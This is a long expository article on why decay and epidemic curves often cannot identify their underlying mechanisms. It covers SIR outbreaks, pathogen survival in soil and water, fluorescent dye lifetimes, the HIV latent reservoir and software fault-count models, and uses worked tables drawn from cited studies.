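The analysis of simulated data also had advantages that a real one might lack. Domenech de Cellès and colleagues fitted the same equations that had produced the data, and treated the vaccine's initial effectiveness, contact patterns and earlier immunity as known. Results from real surveillance data can be more uneven. *Quantifying the impact of vaccination on pertussis dynamics in Sweden* estimates that protection from one whooping cough vaccine, DTaP, lasts a mean of 43.6 years, but could not reliably estimate the duration for another, Tdap.

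### One outbreak, many values of R0

The Shigella counts at least determined R0, but the analyst knew the village's size and how cases were counted. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, consider an ordinary SIR outbreak in which the infectious period and the share of cases reported are both unknown. They prove that for any R0 above 1, some SIR epidemic with that R0 matches the outbreak's average case date, the spread around that date and the number of reported cases.

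To prove this, we run the model with any R0 above 1. As in the earlier SIR example, a longer infectious period with the same R0 stretches the epidemic out in time, so we can choose an infectious period that gives the right spread. We then shift the epidemic in time until the average date matches and rescale its height until the total matches. Shayak and colleagues extend the result to populations divided into groups. With 30 groups there are 900 reproduction numbers, one for each pairing of groups, and an enormous range of values can match the same three statistics.

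As they point out, two curves can share these statistics without looking much alike. A complete, noise-free curve does determine R0. Cases initially grow at the rate (R0 − 1)/τ and finally decline at the rate (1 − R0·S∞)/τ, where τ is the infectious period and S∞ is the share of people never infected. Dividing one rate by the other cancels τ, and since R0 also determines S∞, each possible ratio corresponds to exactly one R0.

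The trouble is that the final decline comes when there are few cases left to count. Shayak and colleagues fitted the SIR model to 84 days of New York City's Omicron cases in the winter of 2021–22, and found two very different sets of values that fitted about equally well:

| | First fit | Second fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
| R0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Relative error | 6.4% | 5.9% |
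| Initial growth rate per day | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Final decline rate per day | 0.130 | 0.038 |
| Share of the modelled population infected | 59% | 99.6% |

The two curves nearly coincide until late in the outbreak. Estimating the growth and decline rates directly from the data gives a third estimate, with an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of ten days. London's data gives a similar pair of fits, with infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days.

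In a mix, a persistent cause would also show up mainly in the tail, but a slow final decline in New York could simply mean that people stay infectious for a long time. The tail was also hard to observe because the record ended while a newer variant, BA.2, was replacing the first Omicron strain.

The growth rate hardly differs between the fits, so outside information about the infectious period would resolve most of the ambiguity. For instance, if clinical studies put the infectious period at five days, a growth rate of 0.175 would imply an R0 of about 1.9.

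### Varied susceptibility or interventions?

Differences between people can also be confused with the effects of policy. If some people catch an infection much more easily than others, they tend to catch it first. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows without any change in behaviour, just as it would slow under a lockdown.

Mohammed, Robertson and Gomes (2025), in *On the simultaneous inference of susceptibility distributions and intervention effects*, tested whether case counts can separate the effects of varying susceptibility from those of interventions. They simulated epidemics with an R0 of 3 in a population of 100,000. Everyone was equally susceptible in some epidemics, while in others susceptibility had a coefficient of variation of 141%. Some also had interventions that began on day 15 and cut transmission to 30% of its normal level by day 20. They made 200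 datasets for each setting and fitted both a model with uniform susceptibility and one that allowed it to vary.

When susceptibility varied and there were no interventions, the fitted uniform model accounted for the slowdown with a nonexistent intervention around day 28 that cut transmission to 35%. But it fitted badly enough for an analyst to notice. It scored 2,133 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), compared with 816 for the varied model. Lower AIC scores are better, because the criterion penalises both poor fit and extra parameters.

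The mistake was harder to spot when varied susceptibility and interventions were both present. Both models then fit the first 100 days reasonably well, although the AIC scores still favoured the varied model (713, against 728 for the uniform model). The uniform model overestimated the effect of the interventions, estimating that they had cut transmission to 24% instead of 30%. It forecast a second wave peaking at nearly 2,750 cases a day, while the varied model forecast a peak between 300 and 1,000, which was close to the true figure.

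An analyst who fits a model that allows for a mix may also make the opposite error and find a small mix that isn't there. When everyone was equally susceptible and there were interventions, the varied model estimated a coefficient of variation of 20%, with an interval from 4% to 91% that excluded the true value of zero. Comparing the models helped in this case, since the AIC gave no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

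With a single epidemic, the estimates of variation and of the transmission remaining under interventions had a correlation of 0.974. More variation combined with weaker interventions fitted almost as well as the true values. Mohammed and colleagues therefore added a second epidemic that started with ten times as many infectious people, so the same interventions began at a later stage of the epidemic. Fitting both epidemics together narrowed the interval for variation by 93% and the interval for the interventions' effect by 86%.

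The second epidemic helps because interventions start on a fixed date, whereas the loss of highly susceptible people depends on how many infections have already happened. The comparison only works if the two places are alike. In the simulation they had exactly the same R0, variation and interventions, which no two real places would have.

### What decides whether counts are enough

Whether counts can reveal the slow or hidden part depends partly on how many cases it causes during the counting period. Persistent *Shigella* caused about one case in the whole outbreak, while the slow source in the earlier two-source example caused nine or ten incidents every week. The vaccine simulations show the same effect. Domenech de Cellès and colleagues tried a less effective version of the two-year vaccine, which let more vaccinated people become infected. With 71% variation, the average width of the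 interval for the mean duration fell from 10.4 years to 0.6.

The record also has to be long enough for the slow process to have visible effects. In *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission*, Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2016) generated cholera data from five models that differed in how people caught the disease and how they lost immunity, then fitted all five to every dataset. Over 100 days, every model fitted every dataset well, including those produced by a different model. Immunity lasted about a year on average, so few people had lost it by then. With three years of daily data, the models with the right kind of immunity loss usually fitted best, though often by a small margin. Lee and colleagues note that real records would be much sparser.

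However, even three years of data were not enough to separate the rate of waterborne transmission from the rate at which the bacteria died in the water, because an error in one compensated for an error in the other. A single decay experiment removed most of a similar ambiguity in the Shigella counts.

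## What measured decay curves show, from seawater to HIV treatment

Many real experiments work like the simulated decay experiment for *Shigella*. Researchers put bacteria in a jar of seawater or soil and count the survivors every few days, with no patients, immunity or case reporting to complicate the decline. The curves often reveal a fast part and a slow part that case counts would hide. But several mechanisms can produce the same curve. A decline also may not continue as the curve suggests, as HIV researchers found when they returned to one that earlier studies had measured for seven years.

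### One curve, three mechanisms

Microbiologists have known since the early twentieth century that some survival curves have long tails, but most risk models still assume a single exponential. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Biphasic Environmental Decay of Pathogens and Implications for Risk Analysis*, recommend a biexponential curve where the data bend:

E(t) = d(ce^(−at) + (1 − c)e^(−bt))

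E(t) is the concentration after t days, d is the starting concentration, a is the fast decay rate and b is the slow one. The fraction of the starting population that appears to decay at the fast rate is c.

They fitted this curve to an experiment by Rogers and colleagues, who added *E. coli* O157:H7 to manured soil and followed it for 120 days. The best fit had a = 0.36 per day, b = 0.069 per day and c = 0.93. Taken at face value, 93% of the bacteria had a half-life of about two days and 7% had a half-life of ten days. After about nine days, most of the survivors came from the slower-dying 7%.

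The obvious explanation for the bend is that the soil received two kinds of bacteria, one inherently hardier than the other. The bacteria could also have started out alike, with some hardening after release. Or the counting method could have produced the bend, since dormant bacteria may not grow in a laboratory dish. If bacteria move in and out of this undetectable state, the curve bends even when every bacterium is equally likely to die.

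The table uses the paper's formulas to show what each mechanism would require in the *E. coli* experiment. The second column assumes that all the bacteria start out unhardened, and the third assumes that they all start out detectable. Rates are per day.

| | Inborn difference | Hardening | Undetectable state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate | 0.36 for 93% of bacteria, 0.069 for 7% | 0.34 before hardening, 0.069 after | 0.069 for all |
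| Conversion rate | None | 0.02 into the hardy form | 0.27 into the undetectable state, 0.02 back |
| Counted after 10 days | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Alive after 10 days | 6% | 6% | 50% |

The three count curves are identical, but a farmer deciding whether the soil is safe would want to know whether 6% or 50% of the bacteria are still alive.

The curve supplies only four numbers (a, b, c and d), while the general model that includes all three mechanisms has six unknowns. Two more facts from other experiments can be enough to solve for the unknowns, depending on which two they are. Knowing both death rates is enough, for example, but knowing the hardening rate and the starting share of labile bacteria is not.

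The bend does not even prove that there are two kinds or states of bacteria, because a Weibull curve, which can represent a continuous spread of hardiness, also fitted the *E. coli* data well. So did two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, joined at day nine. Brouwer and colleagues prefer the biexponential because it follows from plausible mechanisms. They don't rank the curves by fit, since a better fit would be weak evidence about the mechanism. Their model also leaves out a fourth possibility, that the bacteria's death rate depends on how crowded they are.

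They also tested whether a richer experiment would identify the mechanism. In a simulation, pathogens flowed into a tank at a known, constant rate and both hardened and reverted. Each of the three simple mechanisms now had a single best set of parameters, and all three fitted the data equally well. But all three were wrong, because the simulation used a blend of mechanisms. The true death rate of the labile form was 0.4, while the three estimates were 2.15, 0.60 and 0.23. A model can therefore be identifiable and still describe the wrong process. As in the waterborne model, researchers have to measure the two forms separately, perhaps by analysing the pathogens' genes or proteins.

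### A single exponential can err in either direction

A single exponential fitted only to the early decline predicts too few survivors, as in the earlier two-source example. One fitted to the whole record for *Shigella* in seawater instead predicted too many survivors at first and too few after about 20 days.

Brouwer and colleagues simulated the consequences for the Sonora river in Mexico, downstream of a wastewater treatment plant. The water started with about 25 times as much *E. coli* as the US bathing standard allows. They calculated how far it would flow before meeting the standard.

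| Decay model | Median distance | Simulations meeting the standard within 60 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biexponential | 37.7 km | 61% |
| Single exponential, early data only | 21.0 km | 99.8% |
| Single exponential, all data | 78.3 km | 23% |

The early-data model predicts too few bacteria, so relying on it would let people swim in water that was still unsafe. The all-data model makes the safer error of predicting too many up to about 76 km, but beyond that it also predicts too few. The slow part grew in the experiment behind this simulation, which neither model can reproduce. The simulated river met the standard in some stretches and then failed it again further downstream.

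A second simulation modeled *Cryptosporidium* in drinking water that a treatment plant holds for ten days. If all the parasites had a half-life of 10 days, an average of 3.3 people in 10,000 would fall ill each year. With a half-life of 60 days, the average would be 6.0, and the worst simulated year would have 107 cases instead of 23. The example is hypothetical because the evidence that *Cryptosporidium* decays in two phases is mixed, but it does show that a modest fraction of slow-decaying pathogens matters most when safety depends on waiting for them to die off.

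### How precise the readings must be

*Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise, with applications to inverse problems* (Katz, Batenkov and Giordano, 2025) cites a formula for how much errors in the readings can grow when an analyst calculates the size of each part of a mix with known decay rates. Suppose two sources fade at rates of 0.3 and 0.2 a week, and the analyst has readings from weeks 0 and 1. By this formula, the error in a source's calculated size can be up to 23 times the largest error in the readings. Adding a third source that fades at 0.25 a week and a third reading at week 2 raises the factor to about 2,100.

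*How much rate heterogeneity can finite kinetic data hide?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example from fluorescent dyes, which glow after a flash of light and then fade. A dye's lifetime is 1 divided by its decay rate. Kaye and colleagues mixed two dyes whose lifetimes, measured separately, were 0.48 and 4.03 nanoseconds. Zhang sorted about 100,000 photons recorded from the mixture into ten consecutive time windows and divided the count in each later window by the count in the first. A single lifetime of 3.85 nanoseconds fits all nine ratios within their margins of error.

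Timing probably explains much of this. The first window opens 3.1 nanoseconds after the flash, to avoid light from the flash itself. By then, more than six lifetimes of the faster dye have passed, and it has lost over 99% of its brightness. Researchers can miss the fast part of a mix by starting measurements late, or the slow part by stopping early.

Zhang considers every mixture of lifetimes that fits the readings and calculates the smallest and largest share of the light that could come from a given range. With 100,000 photons, at least 54% of the light in the first window must come from lifetimes between 1 and 8 nanoseconds. For the narrower range from 2 to 6 nanoseconds, the minimum is zero, because a mixture of 41% at 1.99 nanoseconds and 59% at 6.06 also fits. So the readings can show roughly which lifetimes most of the light comes from, but they cannot confirm that there is a dye with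 a lifetime near 4 nanoseconds.

Fewer photons give weaker guarantees. With 12,800, the minimum for the range from 1 to 8 nanoseconds is also zero. But if the analyst knows both lifetimes from separate measurements, it rises to 64%, even allowing for constant background light. That is better than the 54% from nearly eight times as many photons without this knowledge. (These figures come from one random sample of photons at each size. Over 300 samples of 100,000, the median guarantee without known lifetimes was 42%.)

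### Finding the largest share that could hide

Zhang also gives an example that can be worked by hand. A sample has two equal parts, one that keeps 3/8 of its signal during each interval and one that keeps 5/8. The analyst doesn't know this, but does know that every component keeps between 1/4 and 3/4. How much of the sample could instead be keeping exactly 1/2?

The true answer is none, but three perfect readings allow it to be as much as three quarters:

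| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half keeps 3/8, half keeps 5/8 | 50% | 26.563% | 14.844% | 8.618% |
| Three quarters keeps 1/2, one eighth keeps 1/4, one eighth keeps 3/4 | 50% | 26.563% | 14.844% | 8.691% |

To show that no more than three quarters could hide, let X be the share that a component keeps in each interval, and consider the expression

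1 − 16(X − 1/2)²

The expression multiplies out to 16X − 16X² − 3. It equals 1 when X is 1/2 and is never negative when X is between 1/4 and 3/4, so its average over the whole sample must be at least as large as the share of the sample with X equal to 1/2. The first reading is the average of X and the second is the average of X², so the expression averages 16 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.265625 − 3 = 0.75. Therefore, in every possible mixture, at most 75% of the sample has X equal to 1/2. The second row of the table reaches this limit, so the limit cannot be any lower.

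A perfect fourth reading would rule out every mixture except the true one, but the two rows differ by only 0.07 percentage points at that reading. An experimenter counting survivors would need to start with over half a million items for that gap to equal two standard errors. If the second reading could be off by 1.6 percentage points, the first two readings would fit even an unmixed sample in which everything keeps 1/2.

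Closer decay rates require much more precise readings to tell apart. In another of Zhang's examples, a signal halves in each interval (a decay rate of 0.693), and two readings could each be off by 0.125 percentage points. Up to 54% of the signal could then be decaying at 0.793, if the rest decays more slowly to compensate. Halving the distance between the rates requires readings about four times as precise, which means counting 16 times as many items. For a signal that already has two close rates, halving all the distances requires about 16 times the precision and 256 times the items.

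These limits are a reason to distrust a single best fit. Zhang analysed how much of the magnetic resonance signal from toluene, a solvent, had a decay time of at least 1.76 seconds. Two common fitting methods gave 21%, and a fit with two rates gave zero. All three agreed with the readings, but so would a share as high as 64%. A much later reading seems to lower this limit to 10%, because only about 6 millivolts of signal remained. But if the receiver's baseline could be off by 11.5 millivolts, the limit returns to 64%. Late readings contain the most information about a slowly decaying part, but small background errors can easily spoil them.

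All of this assumes that the decline is a mix of exponentials. Zhang checked data on drug release from twelve tablets, and every curve had a shape that no such mix can produce.

### A forecast for HIV that failed

HIV inserts its genome into the DNA of CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell. Antiretroviral therapy stops the virus from spreading to new cells, but some infected cells, called the latent reservoir, carry a silent copy of the virus (a provirus) that the drugs do not affect. If treatment stops, some of these cells become active and the infection returns.

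Since treatment blocks nearly all new infections, the reservoir in a treated person resembles a decay experiment. Studies covering the first three years of treatment, and later the first seven, found that its half-life was 44 months. *Anti-proliferative therapy for HIV cure* (Reeves, Duke and colleagues, 2017) gives roughly 70 years as the estimated time to a cure at that rate. Even this slow decay suggested that people treated for decades would have very little virus left.

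McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023), in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, tested this in 42 people who had been on continuous treatment for an average of 22 years. They found 0.62 infectious units per million resting T cells, compared with an average of 0.54 in the earlier study. Continued decay with a half-life of 44 months would have reduced the earlier figure to 0.02.

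This measurement comes from a viral outgrowth assay. Technicians dilute a patient's resting T cells in steps, stimulate them to activate the dormant viruses, and wait up to three weeks to see which samples produce virus. They calculate the number of infected cells from the share of samples that produce virus at each dilution. The result is a minimum, because one round of stimulation activates only some of the viruses that could become active.

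The researchers also used the intact proviral DNA assay, which searches cells for two regions of the viral genome and counts a provirus as intact if both are present. Most proviruses have defects that prevent them from producing infectious virus, and the assay excludes most of these. It misses defects elsewhere in the genome, so its count is an upper limit on the number of intact proviruses. In the same patients, it found about 50 times as many infected cells as the outgrowth assay.

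In both tests, the early rate of decline did not last. The DNA test found an average of 123 intact proviruses per million cells in people treated for less than seven years, and 30 in the long-treated group. A half-life of 44 months would have left roughly four, so the DNA test shows a much slower decline, while the outgrowth assay shows none.

McMyn and colleagues compared a single exponential, a biexponential, and a segmented curve whose rate changes abruptly at a certain time. They allowed the later phase to be growth as well as decay. Segmented curves did best on a score that penalises extra parameters. With the change set at seven years, the outgrowth results implied that the reservoir then doubled every 23 years, but the confidence interval also included no change and a very slow decline. When the researchers estimated the time of the change from the data, it moved to three years. For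 intact proviruses, the best estimate was a half-life of 46 months during the first seven years and a half-life of nine years after that, and the confidence interval excluded a complete halt in decay.

So the data clearly rule out a steady 44-month half-life, but little else. Only four of the 42 people had outgrowth measurements from their early years of treatment, and the rest of the comparison is between different groups of people. Results also vary widely between individuals. *Factors associated with resistance of HIV-1 reservoir viruses to neutralization* gives a range from 0.05 to 16.25 infectious units per million cells for patients in this study and a related one. Still, the four people with early measurements had virtually the same results after 15 to 27 years of treatment. Among the 16 people with repeated measurements, levels rose in eight and fell in eight.

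### Half-lives that depend on when researchers look

Follow-up studies have mostly confirmed that the decline slows. *Selective decline of intact HIV reservoirs during the first decade of ART* (Nühn, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) followed nine people, most of them for about 20 years. The median was 16 intact proviruses per million cells after 8.5 years and still 16 after 20. The group is small, but the study followed the same people over time, which most of the 2023 comparison did not.

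*Intact and Defective HIV Provirus Changes During Antiretroviral Therapy* compared people who started treatment soon after infection, people who started later, and people whose immune systems partly control the virus. The table shows their results alongside others.

| Time on treatment | What the test counts | Half-life | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 8 weeks | Intact proviruses | 5.4 weeks | Nühn and colleagues |
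| 8 weeks to 8.5 years | Intact proviruses | 18.8 months | Nühn and colleagues |
| Years 2 to 5 | Intact proviruses | 12, 19 or 38 months, depending on the group | *Intact and Defective HIV Provirus Changes* |
| First 7 years | Cells that yield virus | 44 months | Early studies |
| After 7 years | Intact proviruses | 9 years | McMyn and colleagues |
| After 7 years | Cells that yield virus | No clear decline | McMyn and colleagues |

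Each of these figures applies to one period, one test and one group of patients, so none of them is the half-life of the reservoir. Extending any of them far beyond its period would give a wrong forecast.

The number of phases researchers detect also depends on when they take samples. *Rapid biphasic decay of intact and defective HIV DNA reservoir* compared two-phase and three-phase models for people who started treatment early, and chose two phases, with the decay rate changing at five weeks. *Intact HIV DNA decays in children* also found two phases, but the researchers suspect that more frequent samples in the first months would have revealed a third.

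A curve can also flatten because the test reaches its detection limit. Khetan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Intact and Defective Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1 (HIV-1) Proviruses*, studied 26 young people who had been infected at birth and treated since early childhood. In those whose treatment had suppressed the virus by their first birthday, intact proviruses fell by an estimated 33% a year for five years and by 4% a year after that. But 67% of this group's samples had too few intact proviruses to detect, and the researchers recorded each of these as half the detection limit. This method makes the curve level off eventually, even if the reservoir keeps shrinking. The 33% estimate was also very uncertain, with an interval from a 64% annual fall to a 25% annual rise.

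Some people may not have a plateau. Vela, Carrere and colleagues (2024), in *Profound reduction of HIV-1 reservoir cells over 3 decades of antiretroviral therapy*, studied twins who started treatment ten weeks after birth and continued for 28 years. Their intact proviruses fell by a factor of about 4,000 to 13,000. If the decline was steady, the half-life was just over two years. Two people are too few to show how common this is, but their case suggests that the virus does not inevitably produce the plateau seen in adults.

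### Why long-lived cells are not the whole explanation

According to the review *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models*, many researchers originally believed that latently infected cells must live for a very long time. On that view, the reservoir is like the bacteria with an inborn difference. Short-lived cells die first, and the curve flattens as long-lived ones make up more of what remains. Such a mix could produce a decline too slow to measure, so researchers cannot rule it out from the shape of the curve.

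The viruses' genes provide better evidence. HIV makes frequent errors when it copies itself, so separate infections tend to leave slightly different proviruses. When an infected T cell divides, it copies the provirus along with its own DNA, so both daughter cells carry the same one. McMyn and colleagues sequenced one gene in viruses that grew from separate samples of the same patient's blood. On average, 80% matched at least one other virus from that patient, compared with 53% in earlier studies of people treated for an average of nine years. Cells that survived without dividing would not produce these matches.

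Two cells with the virus inserted at the same place in their DNA probably have a common ancestor, because two separate infections are unlikely to hit exactly the same place. This is stronger evidence than a match in one gene, which does not prove common ancestry. *Evolution of the HIV-1 integration site landscape and inducible reservoir* reports that, in people who started treatment soon after infection, 2.9% of insertion sites belonged to copied cells at first and 12.9% did after five more years of treatment. Pinzone, VanBelzen and colleagues (2019) had already concluded in *Longitudinal HIV sequencing reveals reservoir expression leading to decay* that cell division was obscuring an underlying decay.

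It is less clear which cells are dividing. Nühn and colleagues saw no sign of massive growth in a few families of cells, and think the main cause may be the slow background division that maintains the body's supply of T cells. McMyn and colleagues suggest that a rare group of infected cells with easily reactivated viruses may be multiplying, which would explain why their outgrowth results held steady or rose while intact proviruses slowly declined. *HIV-1 reservoir inducibility and immune phenotypes after prolonged analytical treatment interruption* reports a similar pattern in people who had once paused treatment. More than ten years after they resumed it, the amount of viral DNA was much the same, but more of the reservoir could be reactivated.

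A decay curve with several phases doesn't prove that there are several populations with different lifespans. *Clonal heterogeneity and antigenic stimulation shape persistence of the latent reservoir* (Garcia Noceda, Kher and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which all latently infected cells have the same background rates of division and death. Families of cells differ in how easily their virus reactivates and in how often the immune system happens to stimulate them to multiply. Families whose virus reactivates easily tend to disappear, while a few whose virus reactivates less easily grow large. The model reproduces the fall of virus in the blood over days, the fall of viral DNA over months, and the 44-month half-life of cells that yield virus, without assigning a separate, fixed half-life to any group of latent cells.

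The 44-month half-life reflects cell division as well as cell loss. Reeves and colleagues modelled the reservoir's rate of change as the rate of cell division minus the rates of death and reactivation. Counts determine only this difference, not the separate rates. For central memory cells, a common type of T cell in the reservoir, they used a division rate of 0.015 a day and calculated a death rate of 0.0155. If these cells divided just 3.5% more often, the reservoir would stop shrinking, so a plateau doesn't require a large biological change.

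Cells with very different lifespans and division rates can give the same count. The table uses the paper's rates to compare reservoirs made entirely of one type of T cell. The last column shows what would happen if a drug cut cell division to a tenth of its original rate.

| Cell type | Division rate per day | Death rate per day | Half-life on standard treatment | Half-life with the added drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
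| Naive | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 44 months | 10 months |
| Central memory | 0.015 | 0.0155 | 44 months | 7 weeks |
| Effector memory | 0.047 | 0.0475 | 44 months | 16 days |

On standard treatment, counts from blood samples could not distinguish these reservoirs, however many samples were taken over time. Adding a drug that changes how fast the cells divide, but not how fast they die, would separate them within months. The real differences may be smaller than those in the table. *CD4+ T cells with latent HIV-1 have reduced proliferative responses* reports that, in laboratory tests, cells with intact proviruses produced fewer offspring than uninfected cells in every person studied.

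Limited evidence from patients suggests that slowing T cell division shrinks the HIV reservoir. In a small trial, Chapuis and colleagues added the drug mycophenolate mofetil to people's HIV treatment for 24 weeks, which cut a marker of T cell division by about half. Reeves and colleagues calculated that this should shrink the reservoir 10- to 40-fold. The outgrowth assay showed a 10- to 100-fold drop in five patients but no meaningful decline in others.

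## What software failure records say about faults not yet seen

HIV researchers can count some of the remaining infected cells in a blood sample, but software engineers have no such test for the faults, or flaws in the code, that remain in a program. They see only failures, which are occasions when the program crashes or gives a wrong result. Failures usually become rarer as programmers fix the faults that cause them, and engineers try to estimate from this record how many more to expect.

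Researchers have proposed many formulas for estimating unseen faults from failure records. *Good enough reliability models*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, lists 18 from a single 1987 textbook. *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) showed that several of the best-known formulas are special cases of one model. Its results also explain why a failure record rarely shows which formula is right.

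### A failure rate for every fault

In Miller's model, each fault i has its own failure rate, λᵢ. The time until it first causes a failure follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it is still undetected after time t is e^(−λᵢt). A fault with a rate of 0.01 per hour has a 37% chance of remaining undetected after 100 hours of use, while one with a rate of 0.0001 per hour has a 99% chance. In the model, programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without disturbing anything else.

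The exponential distribution is a reasonable choice if the program receives random, independent inputs and the fault causes failures on a small, fixed share of them. Each new input then has the same small chance of exposing the fault, however long the fault has gone undetected.

Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate at time t:

m(t) = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + …

This is a sum of exponentials, like the incident count with two sources, except that a single number, λᵢ, sets both the size of a fault's contribution and how quickly it fades. Faults that often cause failures therefore dominate the early record and soon disappear from the program, while faults that rarely cause failures add very little to the record and stay in the program longest.

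### Many sets of faults fit the same curve

Any failure rate of this form is completely monotone. The rate keeps falling, but the fall slows over time, and the slowing itself gets weaker. Formally, the first derivative is never positive, the second is never negative, and the signs keep alternating for all higher derivatives.

Miller also proved that the reverse is almost true. For nearly any completely monotone failure rate that tends to zero, there is a possibly infinite list of faults whose expected running total of failures always stays within one of the total given by that rate.

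A few plausible-looking curves fail the test. For example, 1/(t² + 2t + 2) falls smoothly and flattens out, but no set of faults could produce it exactly because its fourth derivative is negative at early times. Real failure records are far too noisy to check a fourth derivative, so in practice almost no smoothly flattening curve can be ruled out.

In theory, the exact curve determines every fault's rate, so the rates are structurally identifiable. But an engineer has only one debugging record, in which each fault appears once, at a random time, or not at all. Estimating the rates from that record is difficult because, as with any sum of exponentials, different sets of rates can produce nearly the same curve. The record may also end before the rare faults have appeared.

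For example, suppose programs A and B each contain 20 faults with a rate of 0.05 failures per hour per fault. Program A also has 10 faults with a rate of 0.001 each, and program B also has 100 with a rate of 0.0001 each.

| Expected number | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in the first 100 hours | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Faults left at hour 100 | 9 | 99 |
| Failures in the next 100 hours | 1.0 | 1.1 |
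| Failures in the next 10,000 hours | 9 | 63 |

The early records match because 10 × 0.001 equals 100 × 0.0001. Until the rare faults begin to run out, the record depends almost entirely on their number multiplied by their rate. A thousand faults with a rate of 0.00001 would also fit, as would even more faults with proportionally lower rates. Miller found that, over a limited period, there is no sharp boundary between models with a finite number of faults and models with infinitely many. A formula that assumes infinitely many faults may even fit the failures of a program with finitely many better than the correct formula does.

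He also proved that no statistical test on a single debugging record can tell two widely used formulas apart, even though they can lead to different forecasts. Both formulas assume that all faults have the same rate, but one treats the initial number of faults as fixed and the other treats it as random.

In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) simulated about 50 failures over 100 units of time from a program that was not improving. Both a straight line and a curve from a popular formula that assumes steady improvement fit the running total. Up to time 100, they never differ by more than about three failures, which is less than the random variation in the data. For the next 100 units, the line predicts 50 failures and the curve predicts about 27.

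Sofer and Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, conclude that nobody can justify a forecast based on a single family of curves. They instead calculate the highest and lowest forecasts that complete monotonicity allows. Suppose the estimated failure rate has just fallen from five a week to four. If we require only that the rate never rises and its fall never steepens, it could stay at four, giving 16 failures over the next four weeks, or drop to three, two, one and zero, giving six. Also requiring higher-order differences in the rate to alternate in sign can narrow this range.

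### Putting the faults back

Forecasting would be much easier if all faults caused failures at similar rates, as some early formulas assumed. An ordinary failure record can't show whether they do, because programmers remove each fault after its first failure. Researchers working for NASA therefore debugged the same programs repeatedly, restoring the original faults each time.

*Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) reports the first of these experiments, and *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) reports the second. In the second, programmers wrote code for tasks such as satellite calculations and missile tracking. The researchers fed each program random inputs and compared its output with that of an older, well-tested program. After each failure, they identified the fault, recorded how many executions it had taken to appear, and corrected it where practical. After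 each run, they restored the original program and started again with new inputs, for a total of 50 runs.

A fault's estimated rate is the number of runs in which it appeared, divided by the total number of executions across all runs before it appeared or the run ended. The table shows some of the 15 faults in one satellite program, D3.

| Fault | Runs in which it appeared | Estimated rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
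| 1 | 50 of 50 | 1 in 2 executions |
| 4 | 50 of 50 | 1 in 36 |
| 5 | 50 of 50 | 1 in 140 |
| 10 | 46 of 50 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 6 | 28 of 50 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 9 | 6 of 50 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 1 of 50 each | 1 in 250,000 |

The most frequent fault occurred at more than 100,000 times the rate of the rarest, though the lowest rates are rough because each is based on a single appearance. Each run uncovered only eight or nine of the fifteen faults, so an engineer with the record of one run would have missed at least six. Some of the later faults were left over from incomplete fixes, so they could not have appeared at the start.

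Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) notes that replication is very rare in software engineering, but that other researchers repeated this work more than once. One replication, Dunham and Lauterbach's *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (1988), tested three radar-tracking programs with 100 automated runs each. One program had only one known fault, so 1988's equal-rate test covered the other two, checking whether all the faults within each program had the same rate. Equal rates would have given test statistics of around 11 for one program and 16 for the other, but the actual values were about 7,000 and 7,800.

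A fault's rate also depends on how people use the program. Nagel and colleagues retested one satellite program, without changing its code, using inputs concentrated near the equator instead of spread evenly over the globe. One fault had caused a failure about once in 100 executions with the original inputs but caused none in about 6,400 executions with the new ones. Another caused failures more than five times as often. The first fault was apparently latent, or close to it, under the new pattern of use.

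### Adams's study of IBM software

The NASA programs were small and ran in a laboratory, whereas Adams's 1984 study covered IBM products that customers were using. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data include no measure of use, but that IBM had one because it charged customers by machine use. Measuring use matters because a fault that has caused no failures in a thousand hours probably causes them less often than one that has caused none in ten hours.

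Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them trouble. He treated failures as random events over a program's running time, with a different rate for each fault. He found that most of the benefit came from removing relatively few high-rate faults, which appeared early in a product's life. Once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer seemed better off waiting to install fixes for most newly found faults until those faults caused a problem, partly because fixes can introduce errors.

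Others have tried to describe the full range of rates in IBM's data. Miller reports that R. W. Phillips of IBM found a power law, in which the number of faults with a given rate is proportional to an inverse power of that rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) report in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that Mullen later found a better fit to Adams's data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Mullen estimated that, for five versions of an IBM product, the highest rate among the middle two thirds of faults was about 170 to 1,100 times the lowest, depending on the version.

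In Miller's version of the power law, the number of faults grows without limit as their rates approach zero, whereas a log-normal distribution describes a finite number. So even with unusually good field data, the estimated number of faults not yet seen depends heavily on which distribution the analyst chooses.

### A limit that does not depend on the rates

Engineers can still set an upper limit on how often the remaining faults will cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 paper, *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derives a limit that doesn't require knowing the failure rate of each fault.

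A fault with rate λ is still present after time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. The derivative of this contribution with respect to λ is

e^(−λt)(1 − λt)

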